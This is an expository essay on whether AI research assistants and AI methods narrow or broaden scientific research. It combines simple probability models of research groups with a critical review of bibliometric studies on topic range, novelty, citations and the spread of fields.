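Any number of research groups can follow the same paper, whereas only one firm can hire an applicant. Suppose ten groups are trying to reduce hospital crowding, and each has time to follow one lead. The assistant's best lead has a 30% chance of being sound, and nine others have a 10% chance each, all independent. The assistant can give all ten groups the best lead or give each a different one.

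| | All ten get the best lead | Each gets a different lead |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one group succeeds, if a sound lead always works | 30% | 73% |
| Chance that at least one group succeeds, if each group has a 10% chance of making a sound lead work | 20% | 11% |
| Average number of groups that succeed, if a sound lead always works | 3 | 1.2 |

In the first row, if all ten groups follow the same lead, nine of them add nothing, so it is much better for them to follow different leads. In the second row, a group will probably fail even with a sound lead, perhaps because the method is hard to adapt to a hospital, so ten attempts at the most promising lead are worth more than one attempt at each lead.

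Sharing the best lead is also better when each group needs its own answer and can't wait to copy another's. The third row shows that an average of three groups succeed this way, but the risk is large because either all ten succeed or none do. If the groups can wait and learn from one another, different leads are better again, because there is a 73% chance that one group finds a remedy the other nine can use.

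A mixture can work better than giving every group the same lead or giving each a different one. If each of ten groups has a 30% chance of making a sound lead work, the chance of at least one success is 29% when all of them get the best lead and 31% when each gets a different lead. It rises to 36% when five groups get the best lead and the other five each get a different one. An assistant that answers each user separately can't arrange this, because it doesn't take account of what it has told the others.

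### Keeping rival approaches alive

These examples cover a single choice, but researchers also change their minds as results come in. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled communities of scientists who repeatedly choose between an established method and a new one, and learn from their own results and those of their contacts. If everyone gives up on the new method, nobody produces more evidence about it, so the community can't find out if giving up was a mistake.

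Suppose an established treatment works for 50% of patients and a new one for 60%. Researchers drop the new one if it works for fewer than half of the patients in a first trial. If ten groups all rely on the same five-patient trial, there is a 32% chance that they all drop the better treatment. If each group runs its own five-patient trial and they pool the results from all 50 patients, the chance falls to about 6%. If each group acts only on its own trial, about three of the ten will drop the treatment on average, but the chance that all ten do is about one in 100,000. The groups that continue can later show the others that they gave up too soon.

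In Zollman's simulations, communities in which everyone saw everyone else's results agreed sooner but settled on the worse method more often than communities with fewer connections. His historical example is a large 1954 study that found no bacteria in patients' stomachs, after which most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s. Such a community needs what Zollman called transient diversity, in which some groups keep working on the less popular approach for a while but eventually give way to evidence. If they never do, the community never benefits from what it has learned.

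Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor later showed that limiting communication helps only when the community is small, the trials are small, and the two methods are nearly equal. Otherwise, the early evidence is good enough to share and act on. Research on hospital crowding might well meet these conditions, because few departments can run a large trial and most remedies probably have modest effects. If the first hospital to limit arrivals had a bad month for some other reason, and every assistant then described the idea as a failure, other hospitals might never try it.

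## Publication records and surveys on whether AI narrows research

Models of research communities show that a shared assistant could narrow a field. Researchers have used publication records, which cover millions of papers over several decades, to check whether AI has narrowed any real fields. These records seldom show how an author came across an idea, so researchers have to infer AI use from features of the paper, such as a method named in its abstract or its writing style.

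### AI as a research method

The best-known evidence of narrowing comes from *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, January 2026). The study analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It excluded computer science and mathematics to focus on scientists who use AI, not those who develop it.

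To detect AI use, the researchers trained one language model to classify titles and another to classify abstracts, then averaged the two outputs. Most of the training examples of AI papers came from AI journals and conferences. The classifier's F1-score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.875 out of 1 when checked against experts' labels for a sample of papers. It labelled 310,957 papers as using AI, or 0.75% of the collection.

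"AI" here covers machine-learning methods since 1980. Support vector machines and principal component analysis, a statistical technique from 1901, are among the most common. The study doesn't isolate the use of AI research assistants. The hospital researcher's paper would count as AI research if she trained a neural network to forecast arrivals, but not if an assistant found her the traffic paper and she analysed her data without AI.

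Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Some of this gap could arise even if AI had no effect, because people who write more papers have more chances to write one that uses AI. If half of all scientists wrote 10 papers, half wrote 50, and every paper had a 0.75% chance of using AI, scientists with at least one AI paper would average about 42 papers and the rest about 27. Hao and colleagues still found an advantage when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but such scientists can differ later for many reasons besides AI.

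To measure the range of topics, the researchers treated each paper's SPECTER2 embedding as a position in space. They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from the same field, found the centre of each group, and measured the distance from the centre to the furthest paper. They repeated this 1,000 times, and the median distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers.

A single odd paper can change this measure a lot. Five papers at positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a line have their centre at 2 and a range of 2. Moving the last paper to 14 shifts the centre to 4 and raises the range to 10. But the AI papers were also more concentrated by a second measure, which uses every paper's position, and their range was smaller in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

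The 4.63% is harder to interpret for science as a whole. Hao and colleagues write that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics studied, but they compared AI papers with an equal number of other papers. Adding AI papers to the literature doesn't remove any topics from it, so the total range would shrink only if scientists gave up work on other topics to do AI research, which this comparison can't show. SPECTER2 may also place two papers close together because both name the same AI method, even if one is about tumours and the other about rocks.

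AI papers probably concentrated in certain areas because those areas had plenty of data. A topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding had almost no relation to AI use. A neural network needs data to learn from, but an assistant can recommend a paper on a topic with hardly any data, so if assistants also narrow research, they would have to do it in some other way.

### Fewer citations between followers

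Hao and colleagues also examined what happens after a paper appears. If n later papers cite it, and there are k citations among those n papers, follow-on engagement is

k / (n(n − 1) / 2)

For example, five papers have ten possible citations among them, so three actual citations give an engagement of 30%. Engagement was 22% lower for AI papers. Hao and colleagues take this as a sign that AI research clusters around popular papers without developing the connected discussion typical of a new field.

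They also found that the papers citing an AI paper covered a range of topics 3.46% wider than those citing other papers. Low engagement may therefore have a more favourable explanation, in that it partly reflects methods spreading successfully between fields. For example, a skin cancer study and a geology study that use the same method for classifying images have no reason to cite each other.

They also warn of duplicated work, because the closest pairs of papers that cited the same source but not each other were much closer than the closest pairs that did cite each other. However, their sample had about ten times as many pairs without a citation between them, and the closest pair in a larger group will tend to be closer anyway.

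Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, also found that AI-based research concentrates on fewer topics, this time in 227 million works that included the social sciences and humanities. They used a language model to identify methods from abstracts. In a check on one journal, the model found AI in 2.1% of papers from their abstracts and in 7.6% from their methods sections. Comparisons based on abstracts therefore count many AI papers as non-AI.

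### Novel papers on crowded topics

Individual AI papers appear to draw on more unusual combinations of sources. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) measured recombinant novelty, which is high when a paper cites journals that other papers rarely cite together. As a simplified example, suppose an emergency medicine journal appears in 2% of reference lists and a traffic journal in 1%. If the two were unrelated, 200 lists in a million would include both. If only four do, the combination is 50 times rarer than expected.

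The study compared 697,551 papers that used AI with 430,165 that didn't. After adjusting for field, year, team size and other differences, AI papers were 16.1 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for recombinant novelty. Papers that applied an existing AI tool had the largest advantage, at 19.1 points. But these tool-using papers were only 2.3 points more likely than non-AI papers to introduce a new phrase that somebody later reused, while papers that adapted an AI model to their problem were 10.2 points more likely.

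These results and those of Hao and colleagues can both be true, because recombinant novelty depends on the references within each paper, while topic range depends on how papers differ from one another. Suppose 100 hospital researchers working on 100 different problems all switch to predicting crowding with neural networks. Each new paper cites machine-learning conferences alongside hospital journals, an unusual combination, so all 100 papers may score as novel even though together they now cover one problem instead of 100.

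This may be close to what happened. Castro-Torres and colleagues found that AI-based papers cite computer science more than other papers do, but don't cite other outside fields more. Much of the extra novelty could therefore come from combining computer science with one's own field. The hospital researcher would get a high score for adding a neural network to her study, even if she had learned nothing from traffic engineers. The combination would stop being unusual if enough people used it, but AI papers are still a small share of the literature.

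### The dispute over online journals

James Evans, one of Hao's coauthors, had earlier reported that citations narrowed as journals moved online. Evans (2008), in *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship*, used a database of 34 million articles to track how citations to each journal changed as more of its issues went online. According to his model, putting five more years of issues online, both free and by subscription, would reduce the number of articles cited from a typical journal in a year from 600 to 200. Citations also shifted to newer articles.

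Evans suggested that people who leafed through printed journals came across articles they weren't looking for, while people who searched online and followed links quickly found what everyone else was citing. Phil Davis argued in The Scholarly Kitchen's *online journal paradox* (2008) that the cause was the tools for linking and ranking articles, not online access itself. If he was right, Evans's result is more relevant to research assistants, which also rank articles. Davis was less worried than Evans about the outcome, because he thought ignoring much of the literature might be a sign of efficiency.

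*The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007* (Larivière, Gingras and Archambault, 2008) found the opposite trend in 27 million papers. In medicine, 80% of the citations made within two years went to the most-cited 24% of papers in 1990 and the most-cited 33% in 2005. Citations in the natural and social sciences also spread out, and an earlier study by the same team had found that researchers were citing older work, not newer. The team concluded that Evans's effect was either marginal or an artefact.

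Their data didn't include online availability, so they couldn't test his claim directly. Evans had also found that the number of different articles cited rose every year, but he argued that it would have risen faster without online journals. For example, if the number rose from 100 to 150 but would otherwise have reached 180, online access had a narrowing effect even though citations spread out overall. The overall trend can't show how many articles would have been cited without online journals, and Evans's estimate depends on his statistical model.

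Later work supports the trend that Larivière and colleagues described. In *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations*, Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière (2023) found that citations had become less concentrated, mainly because fewer articles go uncited. Online search may have changed what researchers read, but it evidently didn't stop citations from becoming less concentrated.

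### AI search and the works that scientists cite

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to studying research assistants. It uses records of 246 million visits to arXiv papers to compare readers who arrived from Bing with readers who arrived from Google, before and after Microsoft added a GPT-4 chatbot to Bing in February 2023.

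They also studied citations in preprints posted up to June 2024. They counted an author as having adopted language models from the first abstract that showed statistical signs of machine-assisted writing. They then compared adopters' citations before and after that point with those of similar non-adopters.

| Works that people read or cited | Readers from Bing after the chatbot's release | Authors who adopted language models |
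|---|---|---|
| Books | 26.3% higher rate of visits | 11.9% more likely to cite them |
| Age | 0.18 years younger | 0.38 years younger |
| Citations the works already had | Fewer | 2.3% lower impact |

AI search didn't drive these readers towards the most-cited work. The results are the opposite of what one might expect, given that language models tend to suggest famous papers when they recommend references from memory. Bing's chatbot searched the web, which may explain the difference.

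Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that language models help people find more diverse work. Two of their three measures, the work's lower age and its lower citation counts, may partly be the same result, because newer papers have had less time to collect citations. This makes the evidence weaker than three separate measures would provide. Kusumegi and colleagues also treat a shift towards newer work as a sign of breadth, whereas Evans had treated it as a sign of narrowing.

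None of the measures shows whether the works came from another field. Nor do they show whether readers found different works from one another, since thousands of people could have found the same new paper. The Bing comparison includes people who never opened the chatbot. An author who used a language model to polish an abstract may also have found the references without one. According to AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026), the team counted only citations it could confirm as real, so the results leave out any that a model invented.

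### What changed after 2022

*Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that scientists' work became broader rather than narrower after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The study followed 775,323 scientists, most of them in biomedical research. The average number of fields in which each one published rose from 2.3 in 2022 to 2.8 in 2025, 15.6% above the earlier trend. The share who published in a field that was new to them rose from 30.4% to 35.5%. Papers also spread more evenly over topics in major fields, so the scientists weren't all moving to the same few topics.

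The way Zheng and colleagues chose the scientists could exaggerate the change. Each scientist needed at least three papers from 2023 to 2025, but only three from all the years before 2022. This favours people who were unusually productive after 2022, and more papers give a person more chances to appear in a new field. The increase remained after adjusting for the number of papers, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

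It's less clear that language models caused the change. Zheng and colleagues couldn't see who used AI to find papers or plan projects, so they looked for signs of AI writing. They cite a survey of 816 scientists in which people who used AI for writing were 2.2 to 5.6 times more likely to use it for other research tasks, such as searching for information. Scientists whose papers showed the strongest signs of AI writing already worked in more fields than others before ChatGPT, and the gap widened afterward. Zheng and colleagues think that adventurous scientists were quicker to try the new tools and that the tools also helped them explore, but their data can't separate these effects from other changes, such as new funding or habits formed during the pandemic.

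Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, looked for changes in the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. They measured how much the words and technical terms in pairs of papers differed. The average difference hardly changed in physics or mathematics. Computer science papers had been growing more alike since well before 2022, as the field converged on deep learning, and this trend slowed slightly after 2021.

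Much of the large apparent increase in similarity among health and life science papers after 2022 came from standard passages about licences, data and authors' contributions. When Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 stock terms found in these passages, the trend became much flatter. Without that check, they might have mistaken a change in journals' formatting for a loss of ideas caused by language models.

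Neither study found clear signs that language models had narrowed research by 2025, but projects take years, and work on many of these papers began before capable assistants existed. The effect could also change direction as AI improves. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes two models by the economist Joshua Gans in which moderately capable AI makes incremental research easier, so scientists do more of it. In these models, scientists choose more novel research only once AI can help with questions further from existing knowledge.

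### Do distant combinations pay?

Research that spans more fields isn't necessarily better, and the usual evidence that it is comes from citations. *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi et al., 2013) examined the pairs of journals cited together in 17.9 million papers. The papers most likely to be highly cited combined mostly conventional pairs with a few very unusual ones. An example would be a hospital paper with 40 references from emergency medicine and two from traffic engineering. About 9% of papers with this mix were among the most-cited 5%, nearly twice the average rate.

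*Long-Distance Interdisciplinarity Leads to Higher Scientific Impact* (Larivière, Haustein and Börner, 2015) found that papers citing widely separated specialties received the most citations relative to their fields. But *Does Interdisciplinary Research Lead to Higher Citation Impact?* (Yegros-Yegros, Rafols and D'Este, 2015) found that combining neighbouring fields drew more citations than combining very distant ones. *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill and colleagues, 2025) found that the impact of researchers' papers fell steeply as the researchers moved further from their own earlier work.

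Some of these results are compatible, because a paper can combine distant fields without anyone leaving their own. If the hospital researcher writes her paper with a traffic engineer, the references may come from distant fields while each author stays close to familiar work. If she instead teaches herself traffic engineering from papers an assistant finds, she still lacks the engineer's experience and takes on the risk that Hill and colleagues measured.

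All these studies cover only projects that led to a publication. Suppose researchers start 100 projects that borrow from a distant field and 100 that don't. Twenty of the distant projects lead to papers, averaging ten citations each, and 60 of the others do, averaging six. The distant papers are cited more, but the distant projects averaged only 2 citations per project started, compared with 3.6 for the others. Someone deciding whether to follow an assistant's suggestion needs the comparison per project started, which can't be made from publication records.

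Scientists who publish distant combinations may also differ from other scientists. A large, well-funded team can afford a risky project and would probably attract citations whatever it published. Statistical adjustments can account for team size or field, but not for everything that makes a team good.

Even a fair comparison of citations wouldn't measure usefulness very well. A paper that draws on two fields has two groups of potential readers, so it may get more citations without helping either group more. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against novelty in science*, found that highly novel papers were more likely to become top-cited in the long run but not in the first few years, so early counts can miss them. Castro-Torres and colleagues found that AI-based papers get more citations than others, but that journals in most fields also retract them more often. Citations can also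 miss practical use, since 50 hospitals could reduce crowding by limiting arrivals after reading the researcher's paper and never cite it.

### More hypotheses than anyone can test

A tool that supplies good ideas may not speed up research if scientists already have more ideas than they can test. If AI speeds up only the early stages of a project, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

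A longer list of untested ideas can help a scientist by giving her more to choose from, but only if she can tell which ideas are better.

Suppose a laboratory can test ten ideas a year, and one idea in ten is sound. A quick check, such as a simulation, would rule out half of the unsound ideas and none of the sound ones. The table shows how many sound ideas the laboratory would confirm in a year, ignoring any backlog from earlier years.

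| | 12 new ideas a year | 24 new ideas a year |
|---|---|---|
| No quick check | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Quick check first | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Without the check, doubling the number of ideas only lengthens the backlog. With 12 ideas, the check leaves fewer than seven to test, so the laboratory has time to spare. Combining extra ideas with better checking therefore adds more than the two would add separately.

Language models may be making sophisticated prose less reliable as a quick sign of careful research. Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors posted 36% to 60% more preprints after adopting language models, depending on the repository. Among papers written without such help, those with more complex writing were more likely to reach a journal or conference, but the relationship was reversed among papers written with it.

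Checking ideas can also narrow research again. The hospital researcher can judge an idea about nurse staffing in minutes because she knows the evidence, but she might need a week to tell whether the traffic engineers' remedy could work in her department. If she has 30 ideas to check and starts with the quickest, the traffic paper may stay at the bottom of her list.
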